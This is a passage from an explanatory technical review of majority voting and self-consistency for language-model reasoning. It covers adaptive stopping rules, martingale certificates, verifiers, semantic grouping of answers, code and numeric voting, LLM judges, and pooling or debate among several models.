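as *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives. Here $I_{1/2}$ is the share of the Beta distribution that lies below one half. The same probability is easy to work out with coins, because it equals the chance of getting at most $v_1$ heads in $v_1+v_2+1$ fair flips. Four votes to none give 31/32, or 97%. With a cutoff of 95%, sampling stops at 4–0, 6–1, 8–2 or 9–3.

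Adaptive-Consistency saves the most samples when the samples agree early or when there are few possible answers. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, it matched the accuracy of the full vote with fewer than five samples per question on average. On a test of true-or-false expressions, it needed 7.9 times fewer samples and lost no accuracy. Its results on harder tests are more mixed. In comparisons by Iwase and colleagues, it needed less computation than their own method where single samples were nearly as accurate as the vote, but in 2 of 12 combinations it stopped too early to reach the target accuracy.

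Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, a later alternative, stops sampling when the last few answers all agree. *BARS* (2026) tests it with windows of two to four samples. Iwase and colleagues found this rule too strict when wrong answers vary a lot, because a single stray answer means the run of matching answers must start over. Other methods share one budget among many questions and give the next sample to the question whose outcome is least certain, as *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes.

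All of these rules save computation but take longer. Forty samples can run at once, but checking after each one means waiting for it to finish before starting the next. Drawing samples in small batches and checking after each batch is a reasonable compromise.

### What a stopping certificate certifies

Checking after every sample also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose two answers are equally probable. The first four samples all agree 12.5% of the time, and the Beta formula then gives a 97% chance that their answer is the more probable one. If they don't all agree, each later check is another chance to stop by luck. With no limit on the number of samples, the rule would eventually stop on every such question.

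Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, designed the Martingale Majority Certificate to avoid this. The user picks an error rate $\varepsilon$, and the chance of ever stopping on an answer that isn't the model's most likely one stays below $\varepsilon$, however often the user checks. The principle is that of a bet:

1. Start with a stake of 1 and choose a leading answer and a rival.
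2. Before each new sample, bet a fraction $\lambda$ of the stake on the leader. Multiply the stake by $1+\lambda$ if the sample gives the leader and by $1-\lambda$ if it gives the rival. Leave it alone otherwise.
3. If the leader is in fact no more likely than the rival, the stake doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality, a standard result about such bets, then limits the chance that it ever reaches $1/\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$.
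4. Stop when the stake reaches $1/\varepsilon$.

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the stake has to reach 20, which takes eight votes in a row for the leader.

The full certificate requires the leader to beat the runner-up and, separately, all the remaining answers combined. The second condition can be too demanding. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.40 and three wrong ones have 0.20 each, the two behind the runner-up total 0.40, so the leader never beats them. *CITE* (2026) replaces this condition with a test of whether one answer, named in advance, is more likely than any other.

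If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the leader and the runner-up, the certificate takes roughly

$$N \approx \frac{2(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

samples. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ that is about 8 samples for probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, about 60 for 0.60 and 0.30, and about 2,000 for 0.45 and 0.40. The dependence on the squared lead is the same as in the convergence bound for a fixed number of samples, but here nobody needs to know the lead beforehand.

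This procedure doesn't check whether an answer is correct. If a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and the right answer 5% of the time, the procedure certifies the wrong answer after about eight samples, as quickly as it would certify a right answer with the same lead. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), which builds a similar certificate for weighted votes, states that certification improves accuracy only if the majority is usually correct, which takes an experiment to establish.

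The guarantee also depends on the samples being independent. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) points out that samples that continue from the same opening passage are correlated. A certificate from such samples may show only which answer is most likely after that opening, and the model might favor a different answer after other openings.

### When a verifier should replace the vote

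A verifier evaluates each answer individually, so it can pick a right answer that appears only once. It may be a mechanical check, such as a set of unit tests for a program, or a model trained to score solutions. Choosing the highest-scoring of $N$ samples is called best-of-N selection.

A good verifier makes rare right answers useful. Brown and colleagues, for example, used software projects' own tests to pick out the bug fixes that worked. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) also cites theoretical work showing that the number of samples needed grows with the square of $1/g$ for voting but only in proportion to $1/g$ for best-of-N, where $g$ is the gap between the top answers. At a gap of 0.05, $1/g^2$ is 400 and $1/g$ is 20.

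A verifier has to be stricter when right answers are rarer. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. If a model is right 30% of the time, 10,000 samples contain 3,000 right answers and 140 wrong ones that pass, so an accepted answer is right 96% of the time. If the model is right only 1% of the time, 100 right answers and 198 wrong ones pass, so an accepted answer is wrong 66% of the time. A verifier should replace the vote when it accepts wrong answers much less often than the model produces right ones. Thorough unit tests and proof checkers can meet that standard. When the verifier is less strict, a vote among the accepted answers can still help if the wrong ones differ from each other.

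Trained scorers are less dependable, and their value varies with the task. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on questions with known answers to rank candidate answers by five features, including each answer's share of the votes and the similarity of the reasoning chains behind it. With Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, a set of questions that are often about obscure people and things, the ranker with 18 samples beat a plain vote over 99. On MATH-500, it was only competitive with other methods.

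A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge, but it may overrule a correct vote. In the web-browsing experiments of *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, using a model to choose among the proposed actions raised average performance. It helped most at steps where the samples were split, but hurt performance at some steps where they already agreed. This is a reason to use such a judge only when the vote is close.

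## How can votes be taken on free text, numbers and code?

In free text, the same fact can be worded in many ways, so a vote needs a rule for which answers count as the same. Suppose a model is asked ten times which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, and it answers "Paris" three times, "It is Paris" twice, "the French capital" once and "London" four times. If only identical answers are counted together, "London" wins with four votes, even though six answers mean Paris.

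| Rule for "the same answer" | Largest group | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | London, 4 | 0.4 |
| Names the same city | Paris, 5 | 0.5 |
| Has the same meaning | Paris, 6 | 0.6 |
| Is about the same topic | Everything, 10 | 1.0 |

Exact matching selects the wrong answer, London, because it splits the votes for Paris among three wordings. The loosest rule counts Paris and London as the same answer, so agreement is perfect and the program could return either city. Agreement rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same matching rule.

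### Grouping answers by meaning

One solution is to check whether two answers imply each other. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, did this in four steps:

1. Draw ten samples and start a group with the first.
2. Compare each later answer with one member of every existing group. A language model reads the question and both answers and judges whether one entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be too.
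3. If the entailment holds in both directions, add the answer to that group. If it fits no group, start a new one.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares.

The largest group gives the majority answer, and the entropy gives an uncertainty score. If $p_c$ is the share of samples in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

In the Olympics example, grouping by meaning gives shares of 0.6 and 0.4, so $H$ is 0.31 + 0.37, or about 0.67. Treating every wording as a separate answer gives 1.28. If all ten answers had meant Paris, the semantic entropy would be zero.

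Across 30 combinations of tests and models from the Llama 2 generation, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignored meaning. But it can group answers wrongly, as when a model was asked when a television service was launched and answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The full date entails the year but isn't entailed by it, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain.

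Even perfect grouping leaves unanimous mistakes hidden, since their semantic entropy is zero, as *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested the tools that decide whether two answers match. They gave a small entailment model 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. The average similarity was only 0.29 out of 1, so entailment models tend to split one answer into several. They also tested a sentence encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. It gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which only the key fact differed, so general-purpose encoders tend to merge contradictory answers. This is a risk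 for methods such as *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), which groups answers by the distance between their encodings.

Hoche and colleagues then trained an encoder to place two right answers to a question close together and a right and a wrong one far apart. On six other models, it raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy to 0.73, from 0.61 with a small entailment model. Farquhar and colleagues, however, had settled on GPT-3.5, whose judgments agreed well with people's. It remains unclear how much the encoder would add to a strong language model.

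No single tool is clearly best at grouping answers by meaning. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared a person's groupings with those made by a language model, an entailment model and an encoder. All three models scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on measures where 1 is a perfect match, and none scored highest on every measure.

A grouping model can also make the same mistakes as the generator. If both confuse two drugs with similar names, the generator will use the names interchangeably and the grouping model will count them as one answer, so the error will not lower the agreement rate.

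### Letting a model choose

Instead of grouping the answers, Universal Self-Consistency puts all the samples into one prompt and asks the model to select the most consistent response. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, tried this with eight samples. On GSM8K, PaLM 2-L scored 90.2%, almost the same as the 90.4% from an ordinary vote. The method also works on open-ended questions, where an ordinary vote can't. On a set of such questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised PaLM 2-L's truthfulness score from 62.1 with greedy decoding to 67.7.

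Accuracy on GSM8K fell when the prompt contained 16 samples. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues attribute this to the longer prompt and to models' imperfect counting. For summaries of government reports, asking the model to pick the most detailed response raised the score more than asking it to pick the most consistent one.

*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2026) tested the method on three newer open models and proposed an alternative. The alternative adds six special tokens to the end of each sample and averages the model's internal representations of those tokens into one vector. Oh and Lee train the tokens beforehand so that answers with the same conclusion get similar vectors. To choose an answer, the program compares every pair of vectors and returns the sample most similar to the others, giving extra weight to close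 matches.

The table shows how often each method chose a response from the largest group of ten, averaged over the three models. GPT-4.1 identified the largest group for long answers.

| Method | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 85.0% | 76.0% |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 88.2% | 79.6% |
| Latent Self-Consistency | 97.8% | 92.4% |

Universal Self-Consistency was only slightly better than random choice at finding the majority. How much accuracy was lost depended on the model. On short answers, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 67.7% with Universal Self-Consistency and 72.2% with an ordinary vote, while the figures for Llama 3.3 70B were 82.5% and 82.7%.

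Latent Self-Consistency matched the ordinary vote on short answers to within half a point. On long answers, it beat Universal Self-Consistency by less than one point on average, even though it picked the majority answer far more often, so the most common long answer is evidently not much better than the alternatives. Universal Self-Consistency sometimes gains accuracy by picking an answer other than the majority one, probably because the model also considers which response is correct.

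The new method added at most 0.9% to the running time, compared with 7 to 18% for Universal Self-Consistency. However, it requires access to the model's internals, and training the tokens can lead the method to treat different conclusions as the same. Its similarity scores also predicted correctness less reliably than a plain count, with a calibration error on MATH of 0.14, compared with 0.08 for the count.

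### Code

Two programs can look different and do the same thing. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, as *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) notes, so researchers run every sampled program on the same limited set of inputs. They group the programs whose outputs all match and return one from the largest group. This method doesn't require knowing the correct outputs, but it relies on the assumption, stated in *UCoder* (2025), that correct programs give identical outputs while incorrect ones fail in different ways.

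The choice of test inputs is a new source of error when programs are grouped by their outputs. A program that sorts a list and one that also removes duplicates give the same output for 3, 1, 2, but not for 2, 2, 1. If no input contains a duplicate, the vote counts them as the same program. An input outside the intended range can instead split the vote between correct programs, because one may return an empty list where another reports an error.

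*Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) measured how much the choice of inputs matters, using 50 or 100 programs per problem from three Gemini 3-series models. With Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy on a set of short Python problems was 86.6% when the inputs came only from the problem description. It rose to 97.2% when a model first listed different kinds of input, such as empty or sorted lists, and then generated examples of each. Given the same inputs, three voting rules differed by at most 1.4 points.

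Jiang and colleagues report gains of 19 to 52 points over an "output-pattern" vote, but that vote discarded every program that failed on even one generated input, and it did much worse than taking the first program with valid syntax. Compared with that baseline, the best of the three rules changed accuracy by −1.4 to +2.4 points. The models already solved over 90% of these problems, so there was little left to gain. In 88 of the 119 cases where one of the voting methods passed over a correct program, a single greedy answer was right.

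Voting improved accuracy more on harder problems. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026), Launer, Hübotter and colleagues scored each program by how many of its outputs matched those of the other programs. Two programs that differ on one input can still raise each other's scores by matching on others. On LiveCodeBench's competition problems, this method raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 30.8% to 41.2% with 64 samples. At least one program was correct on 48.9% of problems, so the vote achieved more than half of the possible improvement. The experiment used the benchmark's own test inputs, and the improvement might be smaller with generated ones.

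### Numerical estimates

For a question with one exact answer, the most frequent number is a sensible choice. Estimates rarely match exactly, so the winner may depend on rounding. If seven samples give 40, 40, 50, 56, 60, 70 and 1,000, the most frequent answer is 40, but rounding to the nearest ten produces a tie between 40 and 60.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Most frequent value | 40 |
| Median | 56 |
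| Mean | 188 |

Rounding the estimates to the nearest ten would produce a tie between 40 and 60. One outlier pulls the mean above the other six estimates. If that outlier were a million, the mean would be over 140,000, but the median would still be 56.

*Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (Brenne and Meske, 2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 30 estimates on each of eight questions. One question was about the cost of rebuilding the New York subway, with a reference answer of $450 billion. Gemini's median was $1.05 trillion, an error of 133%, but a few enormous estimates raised its mean to about $2.3 trillion, an error of 403%.

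The median mainly protects against outliers, and it isn't always better than the mean. Judging by the figures, the mean was closer to the reference answer in at least 14 of the 24 combinations of model and question.

Brenne and Meske found that the mean had a smaller error than the average single estimate in nearly every case. That is partly a matter of arithmetic. If $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the estimates and $t$ is the true value, then

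$$\left|\frac{1}{k}\sum_i x_i - t\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_i |x_i - t|$$

because estimates that are too high cancel out ones that are too low. The mean can never do worse by this measure, so the size of the improvement is what matters. For Gemini's estimates of daily blood donations, averaging cut the error from 17% to 1%. Claude's estimates of one stock price were off by 22.6% with or without averaging, which happens when all the estimates fall on the same side of the truth.

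Asking for several estimates in one response differs from sampling the model repeatedly. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) points out that such estimates are interdependent, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context.

### Ratings and preferences

Many evaluations use a language model as a judge to rate other models' responses. Because there are only a few possible ratings, different responses often share the same most frequent rating. If a judge rates one response 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and another 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, both have a mode and a median of 7, but their means are 7.4 and 6.6. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) therefore averages eight ratings per response and picks the response with the highest mean. Averaging treats the step from 6 to 7 as equal to the step from 7 to 8. The median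 avoids that assumption, and *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) uses it to pool ten answers to each rating question in a survey.

Averages don't remove all ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100, and 59.8% of 7,000 pairs tied. When GPT-5 was asked which response was better and was allowed to call a tie, only 3.9% tied. Among pairs whose scores had tied even though one response was better, the direct comparison picked the better one 78.5% of the time.

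But a judge may pick a winner even when the difference is negligible. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of similarly good responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. Eleven votes were enough to match the 50-vote verdict 95% of the time, though that verdict could itself be wrong. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

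*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) pooled ratings from reworded prompts and measured how well the results correlated with human ratings on three datasets:

| Pooling rule | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent rating | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Mean | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Rating with over half the votes | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| The same, or the mean if there is none | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

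The third rule looks best, but it leaves the hardest cases unrated because it gives no rating when no option gets over half the votes. Using the mean for those cases gives better results than the plain mean on one dataset and worse results on the other two. The plain mean is therefore a reasonable default when every response needs a rating.

Repeated ratings matter less for a model's average score over a large test. In *ListQA* (2026), a judge rated 9,045 answers from each of three Claude models five times. The rating changed between runs for 10 to 14% of the answers, but each model's average moved by less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When individual ratings do matter, *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) suggests concentrating the repeats on responses whose ratings vary most, which cut judging time by about half in its experiments.

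## Does a vote among different models beat the best single model?

A vote among different models rarely beats the best single model when that model is clearly more accurate than the rest. The vote is more likely to beat it when the models are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. Once one model has been sampled many times, only samples from a different model can change the winning answer, for better or worse.

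### How to pool the answers

The simplest procedure gives each model one answer and one vote. Another draws many samples from every model and puts them all into one count. *Best-of-∞* does this by picking a model at random for each sample, with probability $w_i$ for model $i$. If $P_i(a)$ is the probability that model $i$ gives answer $a$, the share of $a$ in a large pool approaches

$$P(a) = \sum_i w_i P_i(a)$$

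and the vote settles on the answer with the largest share.

The two procedures can give different answers. Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question correctly in 10%, 60% and 60% of their samples. If each model casts one vote for its own most frequent answer, the correct answer wins two to one. If the samples are pooled in a single count, with equal numbers from each model, the correct answer gets 43% and loses. With rates of 95%, 40% and 40%, the correct answer loses the vote of three but wins the single count with 58%. A single count gives more influence to models whose samples agree with each other, which helps only if that agreement is a sign of correctness.

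### Weighting votes by accuracy

The operator can also give more accurate models heavier votes. The best weights are easy to derive for a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely beforehand. Assume model $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ whichever answer is correct, and the models err independently.

1. If yes is correct, the probability of the observed votes is the product of $p_i$ for every model that voted yes and $1-p_i$ for every model that voted no.
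2. If no is correct, $p_i$ and $1-p_i$ trade places.
3. Yes is the better choice if the first product is larger than the second, which means

$$\prod_{\text{yes}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;>\; \prod_{\text{no}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

4. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Each model's vote therefore gets the weight

$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and the answer with the larger total wins.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives this derivation, and *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) credits the rule to Nitzan and Paroush. Under these assumptions, no other rule makes fewer errors.

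Suppose a model with an accuracy of 0.9 answers yes and two models with an accuracy of 0.7 answer no. The weights are 2.20 for yes and 2 × 0.847 = 1.69 for no, so the weighted vote returns yes, whereas a plain vote would return no. These votes occur with probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081 if yes is correct and 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049 if no is correct, so yes is right 62% of the time.

The table shows the accuracy of a pool with one model at 0.9 and two others.

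| Accuracy of the other two | Plain vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.868 | 0.900 |
| 0.75 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.80 | 0.928 | 0.928 |
| 0.85 | 0.952 | 0.952 |

When the two weaker models' accuracy is below 0.75, a plain vote is less accurate than the best model alone. The weighted vote always follows the best model, so it has the same accuracy. Above 0.75, both votes beat the best model, and they give the same results because any two models can now outvote the third in the weighted vote too.

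Weighting the votes helps most when the voters' accuracies differ widely. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) shows that for voters not much better than chance, the advantage over a plain vote grows with the number of voters and the variance of their accuracies. For ten independent voters, five with an accuracy of 0.55 and five with 0.65, weighting lowers an upper bound on the error rate only from 0.82 to 0.78. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that a plain majority is the best rule when all voters are equally accurate. This includes repeated samples from a single model, though the majority answer can still be wrong.

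Unlike a plain vote, a vote with these weights requires measuring each model's accuracy on similar questions with known answers. A small test can badly distort the weights. For example, a model that gets all 20 test questions right has an estimated accuracy of 1 and therefore an infinite weight.

The weights also rely on the models' errors being independent. If two models with an accuracy of 0.8 always give the same answer, their combined weight of 2.77 exceeds the 2.20 of a model with an accuracy of 0.9. The weighted vote then always matches their answer, so its accuracy is 0.8.

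With more than two options, the weights also depend on how errors are distributed among the wrong options. With four options and errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the weight becomes $\ln[3p_i/(1-p_i)]$. Two models with accuracy 0.7 that agree now outvote the one with accuracy 0.9, by 3.89 to 3.30, because they would seldom pick the same wrong option by chance. If one wrong option attracts most of the errors, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

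### Mixed pools against the best model

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" (2022) also reports votes among different models on the word problems of GSM8K, with each model giving one greedy answer. The table compares the accuracy of these votes with the average accuracy of the models in each pool.

| Pool | Average of the models | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA and PaLM | 36.8% | 36.9% |
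| PaLM and GPT-3 | 35.6% | 36.6% |
| LaMDA and GPT-3 | 15.9% | 16.0% |
| All three | 29.4% | 33.3% |

PaLM alone scored 56.5% with one greedy answer and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. The experiment shows that pooling a strong model with weak ones can lower accuracy, but it provides little evidence about pools of similar models. A vote between two models with random tie-breaking only matches their average accuracy, so it can't beat the better one. The mixed-model votes also used only two or three answers, compared with 40 for PaLM's own vote.

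In a recent test, a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked each model 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, once each at temperature zero. Accuracy ranged from 0.577 for Command R to 0.905 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The majority vote reached 0.843, about ten points above the average model and better than 11 of the 15, but it got about 19 more questions wrong than Gemini did.

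Manrique and colleagues blame shared errors. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Part of this agreement may be automatic, depending on how the average treats questions that only one model missed. The wide range of accuracies is another likely cause, since Command R's vote counted as much as Gemini's. A weighted vote, or a vote among the top four models, which all scored above 0.85, would have been a better test of pooling.

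At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the models collectively know the answer. But at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. The 98.4% therefore can't measure the models' collective knowledge, and no voting rule should be expected to get close to it.

Alballa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *COMED*, report one test where a plain vote scored lower than a single model and one where it scored higher. On medical questions from MMLU-Pro, a vote among four small models scored 43.5%, while Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four, scored 59.5% alone. On 160 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by academic experts, a vote among three frontier models scored 25.6%, while GPT-5.5 alone scored 23.1%. The difference on the second test was four questions, which could easily be chance.

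### Six models or six samples?

A fairer comparison gives the mixed pool and the best model the same number of answers. Li and colleagues did this with Mixture-of-Agents, a method in which several models draft responses and another merges them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had reported in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* that a mix of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, against 57.5% for GPT-4o. They credited the collective strengths of different models.

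Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, replaced the drafts from six models with six drafts from the best one. They also mixed three specialist models, one each for general knowledge (MMLU), code (CRUX) and math (MATH), in 13 proportions. The table gives the best mix for each test.

| Test | Best mix | Six drafts from one model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 59.1 | 65.7 |
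| MMLU | 68.90 | 69.01 |
| CRUX | 47.00 | 50.75 |
| MATH | 67.62 | 68.42 |
| Average of the last three, same model throughout | 60.04 | 59.69 |

Mixing models beat using a single model only on the combined test, where the single model had to answer all three kinds of question. Only two of the 13 mixes did so, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. Using the right specialist for each kind of question scored 62.73, but that requires knowing which kind each question is.

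Mixing two equally accurate models doesn't always beat sampling one of them repeatedly. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B scored 66.4% and 66.2% on MMLU. Merging three drafts from each gave 70.7%, compared with 69.0% for six drafts from Qwen and 71.3% for six from Llama. In another experiment, Li and colleagues started by merging 30 drafts from Qwen. Adding Llama's drafts raised accuracy by about two points, but adding drafts from a model five points weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

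Across about 70 mixes per test, those with higher average accuracy or greater variety tended to do better, but accuracy mattered more. On MATH, a one-standard-deviation increase in accuracy was associated with a gain of 4.7 points, compared with 2.8 for the same increase in variety. These results apply only partly to voting, because a merging model can pick out a good draft even when no other draft matches it.

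### When pooling corrects a shared error

Shen and Yao give a condition for when a mixed vote should succeed. Let $\bar p$ be the average probability that a model in the pool answers a question correctly. Let $\kappa$ be the share of the expected wrong votes that go to the most popular wrong answer. The pool's margin is then

$$\Delta = \bar p - \kappa(1-\bar p)$$

As with a single model, a large vote succeeds only if the margin is positive. Drawing more samples from the same model changes neither $\bar p$ nor $\kappa$. Adding a different model can help by lowering $\kappa$, even if $\bar p$ stays the same.

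Suppose model A gives the correct answer 40% of the time, the wrong answer X 50% of the time, and other wrong answers the remaining 10% of the time. Model B has the same percentages but prefers a different wrong answer, Y. For each model alone, the most common wrong answer accounts for 83% of errors ($\kappa = 0.83$) and leads the correct answer by 10 points (a margin of −0.10), so a large vote fails. In an equal mix of the two models, the correct answer gets 40% of the votes and X and Y get 25% each. This lowers $\kappa$ to 0.42 and raises the margin to +0.15, so a large vote succeeds. If B also preferred X, pooling would change nothing.

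A weaker model can help too, if its errors differ enough. If B were right only 20% of the time and gave Y 50% of the time, the correct answer would still be the most common in the mix, at 30%, compared with 25% each for X and Y. But if B gave Y 70% of the time, Y would be the most common, at 35%.

Shen and Yao tested pooling with two small base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. On about 17% of questions, a model's confident answer partway through its reasoning differed from its final one. Three outside models then answered the question without seeing either answer. If at least two of them gave the same answer, it could replace both of the model's answers. Otherwise, the one with more support was chosen.

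The method beat the base model's own reasoning in 12 of 14 combinations of model and test. The two exceptions were on math problems, where the base models already got at least 96% right. Average accuracy over seven tests rose from 70.8% to 73.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 72.5% to 75.0% for Qwen3-8B. The largest gain was 8.6 points, for Qwen3-4B on GPQA Diamond, but the outside models answered only 2% of those questions, so their answers can't account for most of it. The next largest was seven points, on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

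However, the outside models included DeepSeek-v4-Flash and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, and Shen and Yao don't report how any of the three would have scored alone. The results show that outside help improves a small model, but not that the mix beats its best member.

A second experiment compared the three outside models with three fresh samples from Qwen3-8B on the same disputed questions.

| Test | Three different models | Three Qwen3-8B samples |
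|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 55.8% | 51.2% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 53.8% | 19.2% |
| MuSiQue | 54.7% | 24.5% |

This is consistent with Qwen's samples repeating its errors, but the different models may just have been better than Qwen. Taking three samples from the strongest outside model would have separated the two explanations. Adding two more models to the panel did not improve results on any of the three tests where Shen and Yao tried it, and led to one fewer correct decision.

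### Debate before the vote

Models can also see one another's answers before they vote. In a typical debate, several agents (copies of one model or different models) first answer independently, then read the others' responses and revise their own for a few rounds. A majority vote decides the final answer.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this with an immediate vote, using five copies of the same model on seven tests.

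| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate looked better than a single agent mainly because it ended in a vote. With Qwen, the immediate vote beat the best form of debate overall only because of two arithmetic tests. On the other five tests, debate was equal or slightly better. With Llama, the immediate vote did better on the arithmetic tests and on most of the others.

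Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model in which each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer. The agent chooses an answer with a probability based on its tallies, then updates the tallies with the answers it sees. Suppose an agent's tallies are 6 for the correct answer and 4 for a wrong one, and the answers it sees are also correct 60% of the time. Five new answers add 3 and 2 on average, which makes the tallies 9 and 6, so the probability of a correct answer is still 60%. This probability can rise or fall in an individual debate, but its expected value stays the same, which makes it a martingale. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy also changed little from round to round.

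Debate can make the vote less accurate even if the agents' average accuracy stays the same, because it makes their answers more alike. A majority vote among five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question is correct 68% of the time. If the agents debate until they all agree, and their average accuracy stays at 60%, the vote is correct only 60% of the time.

The martingale argument assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasoning behind them. If they could recognize a correct argument, debate would help. Choi and colleagues tested a best case by using the answer key to stop agents from abandoning correct answers, and Qwen's average rose to as much as 83.6%. A version that doesn't need the answer key, in which agents kept any answer that matched the majority, did better than ordinary debate but slightly worse than the immediate vote.

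Debate also beat voting on medical questions when prompts told copies of Qwen to act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer, scoring up to 84.2% against 82.4%. On GSM8K, with a different set of roles, voting scored higher, at 93.7% against 89.0%.

Alballa and colleagues state exactly when an exchange between models pays off. Let $q$ be the share of initial answers that are wrong, $r$ the share of those that the exchange corrects, and $h$ the share of correct answers that it spoils. Accuracy rises if

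$$qr > (1-q)h$$

Suppose an exchange corrects 20% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right ones wrong. If 30% of the initial answers are wrong, it corrects 6 of every 100 answers and makes 7 wrong. On harder questions, where 60% are wrong, it corrects 12 and makes 4 wrong. An exchange is therefore most useful on questions where the first answer is likely to be wrong.

In one set of experiments, exchanging summaries of reasoning with one other model on every question raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 65.5% to 74.1% on medical exam questions but lowered it from 58.7% to 53.8% on a broader test. Limiting exchanges to the 31 to 39% of questions where Qwen's samples disagreed or another model confidently gave a different answer raised accuracy on both tests, to 76.2% on the medical questions and 62.9% on the broader test.

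An exchange can also produce an answer that was not among the initial samples, which a vote cannot do. In an experiment with two models, it led to the correct answer on 14.2% of the questions where no initial sample was correct. Some of these correct answers were probably luck, because a model that abandons one wrong option may pick the right one by chance.

Another approach keeps the answers independent and examines the reasoning afterwards. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, merged matching steps from different chains into a tree and had a trained model compare the branches wherever they split. With small models, this was on average about 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote. A judge without the tree did no better than the vote. On GSM8K questions that a majority vote gets wrong even though a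 minority of the answers are right, the method found the correct answer 65% of the time.

### Testing a mixed pool fairly

A vote among different models is worth trying when their accuracies are within a few points of each other and they tend to give different wrong answers. The 0.75 threshold in the example with a 0.9 model assumes independent errors, so real models usually have to be closer in accuracy than that. If one model is much more accurate than the others, they can correct only its few errors but can outvote many of its right answers.

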